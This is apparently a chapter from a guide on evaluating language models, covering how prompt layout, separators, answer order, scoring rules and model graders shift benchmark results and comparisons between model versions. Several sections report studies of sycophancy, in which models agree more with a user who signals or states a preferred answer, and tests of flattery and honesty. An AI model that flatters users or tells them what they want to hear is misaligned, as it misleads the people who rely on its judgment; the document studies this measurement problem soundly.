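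## Wording, formatting and the scoring rule

The tester's choice of prompt layout, question wording and scoring rule can shift a result, as can answer order, labels and the words "yes" and "no". Such a shift does not always mean the model has a weakness. The scoring program may have failed to recognize a correct answer, or the new wording may have asked a different question.

### Spaces, capitals and separators

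In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing only a prompt's layout could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They used 53 tasks and put a few solved examples in each prompt. They varied the capitalization, spacing, separators and numbering style, so that "Passage: … || Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but kept the words, the examples and their order the same.

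The 76-point gap came from Llama 2 13B and is an extreme case. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

Even a gap of 7 points can determine which of two models scores higher. When Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so testers cannot solve the problem by agreeing on a single format.

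Those models are outdated, and later evidence on whether the problem has shrunk is mixed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which switching between plain text and formats such as Markdown or JSON affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, but still affected it. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, MMLU accuracy varied by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B model, but its accuracy was no more stable. On a test of common sense, it varied by 40 points, compared with 29 for the 8B model.

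GPT-4o scored 79% on MMLU with "@" between the examples and 33% with "?". Its average over all 30 characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the result for "?" was more than four standard deviations below the average. A question mark is also an unusual separator and could confuse a reader about where a question ends. Most of the other characters lowered the score far less, but a tester who happened to choose "?" would have badly underestimated GPT-4o.

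Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples made the models steadier and raised Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy by 14 points. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several other remedies on eight small open-weight models. The most successful was batch calibration, which subtracts each answer's average score over a batch of questions and significantly reduced the gap between formats in six of the eight models. But the method assumes that the correct answers are spread fairly evenly, and it lost the most accuracy when 90% of them belonged to one category.

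### Four factors in 50 models

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (ICML, 2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues gave 50 open-weight models the same questions in five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. They looked for changes inside the models as well as in their answers.

Their measure is based on how words work together. The researchers hide words from the model in every possible combination and record v, the log odds of the correct answer, each time. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the joint effect of the two words is

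I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

If these four values were 1.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the joint effect would be 1.0. That is how much the phrase adds beyond its separate words. The researchers calculate such an effect for every set of words, keep the larger ones and compare them between two templates:

change = |I₁ − I₂| / [½ × (|I₁| + |I₂|)]

One question asked which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS", the combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, which was scored as a change of 0.03. The combined effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which was scored as 2. Any effect that reverses sign gets this maximum score, however small the effect was. A model's sensitivity is its average score, which ranged from 1.27 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 72B to 1.75 for Mistral 7B.

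Qin and colleagues found four factors that went with lower sensitivity:

- Models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than almost all of their base versions.
- Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. This held even when the number of parameters in use was similar.
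- Examples in the prompt lowered sensitivity, and for most models the first example helped the most.

All four factors mainly stabilized the effects of small sets of words. Effects involving many words were the least stable to begin with and hardly improved.

A new version can differ from its predecessor in several of these ways at once. If it is larger but also switches to a mixture of experts, the findings do not predict whether it will be more sensitive or less.

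The measure also reveals little about how many answers change, although models with higher sensitivity did change their answers more often. In the examples that Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of the larger effects were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. Their study measured average changes inside the model over five mild variations, while Su and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 30 separators. This difference may explain why model size helped in the first study but not in the second.

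### How a correct reply can lose its mark

Suppose a model answers the planet question with "The planet is Mercury." A scoring program that looks for a single letter marks the answer wrong. If the prompt says "Reply with one letter only", the model writes "C" and the program marks it correct. The model's accuracy appears to depend on the wording, although it chose Mercury both times.

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured how often this kind of failure occurs. Mehta put questions from seven tests into five formats, including plain text and JSON, and collected 140,000 replies from four models. If the scoring program could not extract an answer, it counted the reply as wrong. The table shows the gap between each model's scores in its best and worst formats, averaged over the seven tests.

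| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in share of readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 points | 74 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22 points | 28 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 points | 0.3 points |

The JSON prompt told the models not to use Markdown, but Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with the Markdown symbols that mark a block of code. The scoring program could read only 3% of Phi-4's replies in this format, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. Breaking the instruction matters to a developer whose software needs clean JSON, but the 0.7% doesn't measure what Phi-4 knows about science or arithmetic.

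Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens. One of the five formats asked for reasoning before the answer, so some replies may have reached the limit before giving an answer.

Reading option probabilities avoids having to extract an answer from text, but it can fail when the reply does not begin with an option letter, as in the earlier example of "I believe". Suppose a model has a 98% probability of beginning its reply with "The". The letters A, B, C and D share the other 2%, with 1.0% for A, 0.2% for B, 0.7% for C and 0.1% for D. The software ignores "The", rescales the four letters to add up to 100%, and records A with 50%. If the model had written freely, it might have continued "The answer is C."

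*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, and allowed only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3 4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 100% because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion. Rescaling their probabilities to total 100% gives 50 about 98%, which looks like a confident forecast.

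Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those it got wrong. The researchers then began the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about". With that opening, a randomly chosen question that the reader got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it got wrong 62% of the time, up from 49%.

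Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling. A total below one half is a warning, but the score may still be useful. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" had a tiny combined probability, but comparing the two still helped identify correct answers.

### What happened with a model grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from such scoring rules. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using twelve templates with different instructions and answer formats. They scored the replies both with conventional rules and with a model grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question and judged whether the model's reply meant the same as the correct answer.

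On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when the researchers used option probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points. With the model grader, it was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the model grader, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can differ by at most about 2.5 points. The intended figure was probably 1.7.)

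The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. In the next table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order under every template.

| Question set | Models compared | Conventional rule | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
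| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For MATH, the conventional rule already recognized equivalent expressions, and the model grader was no real improvement. A good scoring program can therefore be as steady as a model grader. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking depended heavily on the template even with the model grader.

In the multiple-choice results, the conventional rule used option probabilities while the grader used written replies, so the difference cannot be attributed to the grader alone. Seleznyov and colleagues compared option probabilities with exact matching of written replies, and exact matching was less stable in all eight models. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with exact matching and 1.5 with option probabilities. Neither option probabilities nor written replies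 always give more stable scores, and the results depend on how well the scoring rule fits the kind of reply the prompt produces.

A model grader makes errors of its own, including the position bias described earlier when it compares two texts. Its scores can also be steady without being accurate, since a grader that marked every reply correct would produce no variation. Hua and colleagues therefore had people check 3,600 replies and found close agreement with the grader. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, reports that its model grader accepted too many wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers went back to extracting the option letter, which failed on only 1.5% of replies.

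On open questions, exact matching tends to reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which only required the reply to contain the expected answer, rejected 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Averaging a model grader's repeated judgments reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent tendency to score answers too highly.

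### Stable scores can hide changing answers

The human check by Hua and colleagues also shows that better scoring does not make every answer stable. On 27% of questions, the model was right with some of the twelve templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different prompts lead to similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 older open-weight models on eight sets of factual questions. Their main measure, "ambiguity", is a flip rate across prompts.

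The table gives results for medical questions from a set called Med-HALT. The prompts differed only in the order of the answer options.

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across orders | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 28.5% | 0.6 points | 56.4% |
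| Pythia 12B | 28.2% | 0.4 points | 50.1% |

The two Llama models have nearly the same accuracy, but Llama 2 changed its answer on almost twice as many questions. As in the law school test, gains and losses largely canceled out.

An earlier summary of this work, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, describes more than half of the answers on some tests as changing between correct and incorrect. The full paper's measure also counts changes from one incorrect option to another. With accuracy near 30%, many of the changes must have been of that kind, so the share of answers that changed between correct and incorrect is smaller than the figures in the table's last column.

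These results do not contradict the finding that a model grader made scores steadier, because the two studies measured different things. Hua and colleagues mainly measured how much average accuracy varied, and Ganesh and colleagues measured how often single answers varied. A company that wants to know which of two versions scores higher may need to know only how much the average varies, but a patient who asks one medical question is affected by variation in single answers.

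Ganesh and colleagues also point out that stable and unstable errors need different remedies. Asking the same question in several ways can expose an unstable error, but finding a stable one requires checking the answer against an outside source.

### When a new wording asks a new question

Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" cannot change the correct answer, but rewording a question might. If a person with a settled view could honestly answer the two versions differently, a model that does so may have answered two different questions. Otherwise, the difference in the model's answers is an artifact.

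The correct answer to "Is tea the better choice?" and "Is coffee the better choice?" can't be "yes" both times, because at most one drink can be better than the other. But someone who likes both could answer "yes" to "Should I go with tea?" and to "Should I go with coffee?" A model can therefore say "yes" more often to the second pair without being inconsistent.

Rewording a question can change how models compare, even when the rewording is meant to keep the meaning. *MemToC* (2026) tested whether models keep their own answer when a software tool returns a conflicting one. Each model's results varied by 7 to 15 points across three wordings of the same questions. Of all the models tested, Qwen 2.5 7B kept its own answer most often with one wording and least often with another.

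Sentences that seem irrelevant to the question can matter too. The prompt in that experiment included a statement that the model could not call the tool again. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B followed a correct tool 9 points less often, but there was no clear effect on how often it resisted a wrong tool.

### Agreement with "right?" across 106 models

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, studied a wording change that does add information. A user who asks "Tea is the better choice, right?" reveals which answer they hope for, while a user who asks "Is tea the better choice?" does not. Parikh tested 106 models, released over about four years, on 20 everyday decisions without a correct answer, from naming a cat to choosing a job. The models could reply only "yes" or "no".

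Parikh asked about both options of each decision, so that a preference for tea over coffee would cancel out. Each question came in three wordings, and each wording had a neutral version, one with "right?" and one with "maybe?". The table shows the models' average rate of agreement. The tag effect is the rate of agreement with "right?" minus the rate for the neutral question, and the last column gives its correlation with a model's place in its family's release order. This column covers 59 models in six families, or slightly fewer for the second wording.

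| Neutral wording | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" | Correlation with release order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is tea the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% | −0.50 |
| The same, with tea and coffee both named first | 31% | 29% | 59% | −0.32 |
| "Should I go with tea?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | −0.11 |

With the first wording, older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?", and newer ones agreed less. For OpenAI's models, the effect went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −8 for GPT-4o, −16 for GPT-4.1 and −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The decline was uneven, with GPT-5 back at −8 and three versions of GPT-5.6 at −8, −16 and −28.

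Adding "right?" shifted the newest GPT model's agreement more than the oldest's, and in the opposite direction. It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by only 4 points, partly because the model already agreed with 91% of the neutral questions, which left little room for an increase. When the prompt named both options, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with only 56%, and "right?" raised its agreement by 29 points. With that wording, the tag lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's agreement by 19 points.

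The correlation of −0.50 also applies to only one wording of the neutral question. When the question named both options, the weaker correlation depended on the GPT family and on models that hardly ever agreed with anything. When the question was "Should I go with tea?", there was no clear relation to release order, because "right?" reduced agreement in both old and new models.

The next table shows how much the neutral question can affect a comparison of successive versions of Claude Opus. It gives the neutral rate of agreement, followed by the tag effect in points.

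| Version | "Is tea the better choice?" | "Should I go with tea?" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70%, −42 | 90%, −18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4%, −4 | 44%, −43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1%, −1 | 31%, −31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21%, −15 | 34%, −14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49%, −19 | 72%, −11 |

Opus 4.7 reacted to "right?" more than twice as strongly with the second wording as with the first. With the first wording, it agreed with so few neutral questions that adding "right?" could hardly lower its agreement. A tester who used only that wording would conclude that the strong reaction seen in Opus 4.6 had nearly disappeared in Opus 4.7.

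The newer models' reaction to "right?" does not extend to all pressure from the user. When the prompt said "I've settled on tea. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less with "right?" but 48 points more when the user had already settled on an option. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model and in all three wordings. Part of that difference is legitimate, because a model can accept that tea might be better without believing that it is.

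To check whether a habit of saying "yes" or "no" explained the results, Parikh replaced the words with letters. "Right?" still lowered agreement in 48 of the 49 models where it had clearly done so before. Much of the extra agreement in the older models disappeared, so some of it had been a preference for the word "yes". A "no" remains ambiguous, because in a sample of longer replies that began with "no", a human reader classed about half as refusals to choose or as "it depends".

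The limit on reply length also changed during the study, from 512 tokens for most of the models tested in July 2026 to 8,192 for reasoning models and those added later, because reasoning models had used up the smaller limit before answering. Newer models were therefore more likely to have the larger limit. The tag effect compares each model with itself, which should remove some of this difference, but more room to reason could still change how a model responds to "right?". Newer models are also usually more capable, so the data cannot show whether release date, capability or a particular kind of training produced the trend. Differences in when the answers were collected are a less likely explanation, because the correlation was −0.47 when Parikh ran the neutral questions and those with "right?" again in a single run.

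### Rewording tests of honesty and flattery

Tests of a model's honesty or tendency to flatter users could be just as sensitive to wording, but the evidence is limited. In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training program spent five days testing 14 models with 26 variations of such prompts, from typing errors to changes in tone. They found no clear relation between a model's capability and its sensitivity to the variations.

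Hypothetical framing was the exception, making models more inclined to flatter the user. More capable models changed less, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that pattern. A hypothetical question differs in substance from a real request, so a different reply is not necessarily an artifact of the wording.

The project used only seven original prompts: two for honesty, two for attempts at persuasion and three for flattery. The participants sent each original 20 times and each variation four times, which let them estimate random variation for those prompts. But seven prompts are too few to show whether capable models are generally steadier on such tests, and many scores were close to the lowest or highest possible value.

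## Testing whether a difference between two versions is real

In Parikh's tests, adding "right?" to one wording of a question lowered agreement far less in Claude Opus 4.7 than in Claude Opus 4.6, but adding it to another wording lowered agreement far more in 4.7. Both versions received the same prompts, so giving two versions the same prompt is not enough to show that a difference between them holds in general.

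### Four parts of a score

A tester can write the score of a version v on a form f as a sum:

score(v, f) = overall average + version(v) + form(f) + interaction(v, f) + noise

The version effect is how far a version's average score across all forms is above or below the overall average. The form effect is how much a form raises or lowers the scores of all versions alike. The interaction is the extra rise or fall that occurs only when a particular version is tested with a particular form. Noise is random variation.

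Subtracting the old version's score from the new one's, with the same form, gives

gap(f) = [version(new) − version(old)] + [interaction(new, f) − interaction(old, f)] + noise

Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the form effect, because it is the same for both versions. The interaction between version and form remains, and sending the same prompt more often does not reduce it.

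Suppose two versions each choose option X over option Y 60% of the time, averaged over both orders. Being listed first raises an option's share of choices by 10 percentage points with the old version and lowers it by 10 with the new one.

| | Old version chooses X | New version chooses X | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X listed first | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| X listed last | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
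| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Suppose two versions each choose X 60% of the time, averaged over both orders, but the old version favors the first option more than the new one does. A tester who always lists X first will report that the new version chooses X less often, while one who always lists it last will report that it chooses X more often. With enough replies, both results will be statistically significant. If both versions favored the first option by 10 points, each would choose X 70% of the time when it was listed first and 50% when it was listed last, so either order alone would correctly show no difference.

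Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a gap. With 400 independent replies in each of the table's four cells, the standard error is about 2.4 points for one percentage, 3.4 for the gap in one order and 4.8 for the difference between the two gaps. The 40-point difference in the example would be obvious, but a 5-point difference would be indistinguishable from noise.

An interaction isn't always an artifact. A company that will use one fixed prompt needs to know which version does better with that prompt, whatever the reason. A result from one form is misleading when a tester presents it as a general property of the model.

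### The dispute over GPT-4's decline

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering…*, reported for Fortune that accuracy on this task had dropped from 98% to 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always replied "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always replied "not prime" would have scored 0%. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but that nothing in the original paper showed a loss of ability.

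In October 2023, Chen and colleagues released a revision that added 500 composite numbers. The first two rows below follow from their counts of right and wrong answers.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites identified correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The revision cut the drop from about 95 points to 33. It also confirmed that the June version called nearly every number composite. But the March version correctly identified 70% of the composites, so it was not guessing "prime" every time.

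The results probably differ because the two studies used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called only those numbers composite and everything else prime would be right on about 67% of the composites, close to the March version's 70%. The March version may not have worked that way, but it would explain how it could do well on one set and fail on the other.

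The prompt also told the models to think step by step. The June version mostly did not, and its average reply on the prime-number task shrank from 638 characters to 4. Chen and colleagues repeated the test without the instruction, and did the same with a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

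| Task and instruction | March | June | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| Prime numbers, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 points |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | −48.4 points |
| Happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% | +5.0 points |

On the happy-number questions, removing the instruction changed the gap between the versions by 53 points, from a large deficit for the June version to a 5-point lead. That lead could be chance, since there were only 500 questions. Most of the apparent decline therefore appeared only with that instruction, though people who relied on it still got worse answers in June.

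In a third test, which had only 50 problems, changing the scoring rule reversed the result. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and once Chen and colleagues removed all text that was not code, its success rate was 70%, against 52% for March. The extra marks are a nuisance for software that runs the reply automatically, but they don't show that the model had become worse at programming.

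Chen and colleagues measured random variation on one task, a set of 1,506 opinion questions. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of the answers changed. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the change between versions. A difference in how the two versions respond to the multiple-choice format could still explain some of it.

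Zou later told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

### Counting changes against an exact repeat

Satla and Nagaraj included the exact repeat in their main comparison. They gave 41 model versions 60 public reasoning questions on topics such as dates and logical deduction. Each version received every question four times: in a base form, with the labels moved to different options, with the options reordered but keeping their labels, and in the base form again.

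The researchers counted an answer as changed only if its content was different, and then calculated

excess = share of answers that differ between the base form and the new form − share that differ between the base form and its exact repeat

Both shares come from two requests per question, so the subtraction is fair. The table gives the excess in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Versions | Temperature | After relabeling | After reordering |
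|---|---|---|---|
| 18, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Llama models | 0 requested | 6.7 (4.6 to 8.8) | 8.2 (5.7 to 10.7) |
| 10 from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 0 requested | 11.8 (7.2 to 17.2) | 16.6 (11.8 to 21.4) |
| 13 from o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | No setting sent | 0.7 (0.0 to 1.5) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.2) |

The table is good evidence that labels and order changed answers in the first two groups, but it can't show why the groups differ. Leaving out the temperature setting could explain the low figures in the last row, but so could the models' training, the amount of reasoning they did or a ceiling effect. Testing the effect of temperature would require running the same versions with and without the setting, whereas each group here contains different models. The groups don't form a timeline either, since the most stable one includes GPT-5 and the least stable one includes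 the newer GPT-5.4.

Of the 60 questions, 50 have an objectively correct answer. On these, reordering changed 113 of 500 answers in the second group, while the exact repeat changed 26. Of the 113 changes, 33 turned a correct answer into a wrong one, 48 did the reverse, and the other 32 replaced one wrong answer with another. Accuracy therefore rose by only 3 percentage points, although more than a fifth of the answers changed.

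GPT-4o answered 39 of the 50 questions correctly both before and after relabeling, yet 11 of its answers changed. Five correct answers became wrong, five wrong answers became correct, and one wrong answer replaced another. The exact repeat changed four answers. GPT-4o answered only 31 questions correctly in all three forms (base, relabeled and reordered). Satla and Nagaraj selected this example after seeing the data, so it shows that answers can change while the score stays the same, but not how often this happens.

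The same control works for comparing two versions. If replacing the old version changes 11 of 50 answers, while running either version a second time changes 4, chance accounts for some of the difference but probably not all of it. One repeat of 50 questions gives only a rough estimate of how many of a single version's answers change by chance, so comparing individual versions takes more questions or more repeats.

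### A gap that survived new instructions

In Guo's study of peer review, Claude Opus 5.5 was much harsher than Opus 4.6. Both versions rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The table shows the share of papers rated 3 or 4 under the original prompt and after each of three changes.

| Form | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 82% | 12% | −68 points |
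| Without the sentence on scoring standards | 95% | 21% | −74 points |
| With a stated acceptance rate of 30% | 92% | 12% | −79 points |
| With a one-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | −43 points |

The results cover 22 to 24 papers per version. Some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the two columns because Guo calculated them only from papers that both versions had reviewed.

The direction of the gap was the same every time, so Opus 5.5's harshness is not an artifact of any one of these instructions. The size of the gap is less certain. Changing the system prompt, the general instructions that software sends with a user's request, had the largest effect. Guo replaced the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool, with "You are a helpful assistant." This lowered Opus 4.6's share of favorable ratings by about 25 points and left all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged. Opus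 4.6's ratings barely changed on an exact repeat, so the drop is probably not due to chance, though the sample is small.

The gap also depended on which papers the versions reviewed. It was 52 points on 183 randomly drawn submissions and 44 points on another set of 57. On 21 papers from the previous year that neither version claimed to recognize, it was only 14 points. Opus 4.6 had a low threshold for a favorable rating, but many of the older papers still fell below it, while Opus 5.5 rated few papers from either year favorably. A test on only the older papers would have greatly understated the change.

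Guo did not reverse the rating scale, so a version that prefers low digits would look harsh in all four forms. Another of Guo's experiments makes this explanation unlikely. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews of 79 papers, then asked GPT-6.1 Sol to rate the remaining critiques. In two runs, it rated 35% and 38% of the Opus 4.6 critiques favorably, but only 1% of the Opus 5.5 critiques. A digit preference in Opus 5.5 could not affect another model's ratings of reviews without scores.

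The tone of the critiques explains part of the difference. When GPT-6 Astra rewrote them in neutral language, a gap of 24 points remained. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. The newer version thus wrote substantially different reviews, which is strong evidence of a real difference but doesn't show which version has the better standard. Human reviewers rated the 24 original papers favorably in 31% of their reviews, which lies between the two versions' shares.

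The versions agreed better on how papers compared with one another. When each estimated a paper's percentile among all submissions, their estimates correlated at 0.73 across 57 papers. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 and 0.94 on the smaller sample. A conference that accepted the top 30% according to each version's own percentiles would get the same decision from both versions on about 46 of 56 papers. With the raw ratings, the versions agreed on 32.

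### What random order can and cannot do

Presenting the options in random order helps stop a position preference from favoring one option. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did this with questions on nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They filled 151 scenarios with different countries and framing sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, and sent each prompt five times to eight models. They reshuffled the options every time and recorded the order.

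On the five-option escalation questions, each position received 16.5% to 22.7% of a model's answers, close to the 20% expected without a position preference. On the two-option arms-control questions, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65.3% of the time, so moving an option from first place to second raised its chance of selection by about 31 percentage points on average.

Jensen and colleagues conclude that position is not a major practical concern. This is reasonable for averages over random orders, but it would be wrong for a test that always listed "cooperate" second, because Llama would look much more cooperative than it is.

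The five requests are not exact repeats, because the options were reshuffled, although the researchers describe them as identical runs. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and this figure reflects both random variation and the effect of order. For the arms-control questions, the recorded orders can be used to separate the two. These questions have two options and therefore only two possible orders, so at least three of the five requests used the same order. Any disagreement among requests with the same order is random variation.

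Random order has another limitation that matters when versions differ in how strongly they favor a position. Suppose that a model chooses by position alone in a share q of its answers. With K options in random order, those answers are spread evenly, so the observed share for an option is

observed share = (1 − q) × p + q/K

where p is its share among the other answers. Randomizing thus removes any advantage for a particular option but pulls the result towards an even split. Two of the five escalation options involved nuclear threats or nuclear use, so answers based only on position would select one of them 40% of the time. The models actually chose them 8% to 23% of the time. A version with a weaker position preference could therefore appear less inclined to use nuclear weapons without having changed its judgment of the scenarios.

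### The "generational gradient" study

This limitation affects a study that found a steady improvement from one generation of models to the next. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models between February and June 2026 for tendencies such as flattery and false balance. Each item was a short passage with a blank and five possible completions, which the researcher scored from 1 to 5. On most scales, a higher score meant more of an undesirable tendency. The newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons.

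| Older and newer model | Scales on which the newer model scored lower |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

Three smaller updates, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, showed no such pattern.

Bosnjakovic shuffled the options into a fixed order for each item, so every model saw the same order and no score was tied to one position. This rules out the simplest artifact, in which low scores always come first. But position can still affect the results, because answers based on position alone would average 3, the middle of the scale. If a model's other answers average 1.5, its overall score would be 1.80 when position decides 20% of its answers and 1.58 when it decides 5%. A newer model could therefore score lower only because position influences it less.

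Bosnjakovic also reversed the scale for false balance, using new items, and the ranking of companies stayed the same. OpenAI's models averaged 1.32 on the original scale and 4.51 on the reversed one, while Meta's averaged 1.67 and 4.12. This rules out a general preference for one end of the scale but not the pull towards the middle, because Meta's average was closer to 3 both times. The reversal covered only one of the scales and compared companies, not successive generations.

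The models also differed in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 belong to different size classes, and GPT-4.1 answers directly, whereas GPT-5 reasons first by default. Bosnjakovic tested each model once at a temperature of 0, so the study has no exact repeats to show how much the scores vary. Some changes were also tiny. Claude's average fell from 1.36 to 1.32 on one scale and from 1.45 to 1.40 on another, and each drop counted as much as a large improvement.

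The reported probability of getting 26 or more improvements by chance, 3 in 100,000, is correct only if the 30 comparisons are independent. But they come from only four pairs of models, and several scales measure closely related forms of flattery. All four pairs moved in the same direction, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16. The results suggest a real trend, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported figure implies.

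### Counting related releases

The same problem arises whenever a tester averages over many versions. Suppose four releases of one model family each score 10 points lower than their predecessors, and the only new release of another family scores 10 points higher. The average change is −6 points across releases but 0 across families. Both averages are correct. The first describes the five releases tested, and the second weights the families equally so that the one with the most releases does not determine the result.

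Satla and Nagaraj calculated the average difference in two ways, counting either every version or every family equally. In one experiment, models rated an answer higher on a seven-point scale when told that they had written it than when told that another model had. The difference was 0.10 points when every version counted equally and 0.13 when every family did. The conclusion holds either way, but a large gap between the averages would have meant that the result came mainly from one family.

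### Testing with many prompts

The most direct way to find an interaction is to measure the gap between two versions using several forms of the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues argued for this practice, known as multi-prompt evaluation, in *State of What Art?* (2024). One reason for it is that rankings can reverse. Sclar and colleagues found that the ranking of two Llama models reversed when only the prompt's layout changed. GPT-4's March version lost its lead on the happy-number task when the instruction changed.

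A tester should give both versions the same set of forms and report the average gap, its spread and the number of forms in which each version leads. If the forms are a random sample of those that people might use, the standard error of the average gap due to the choice of forms is

SE = s/√F

where F is the number of forms and s is the standard deviation of the gap across them.

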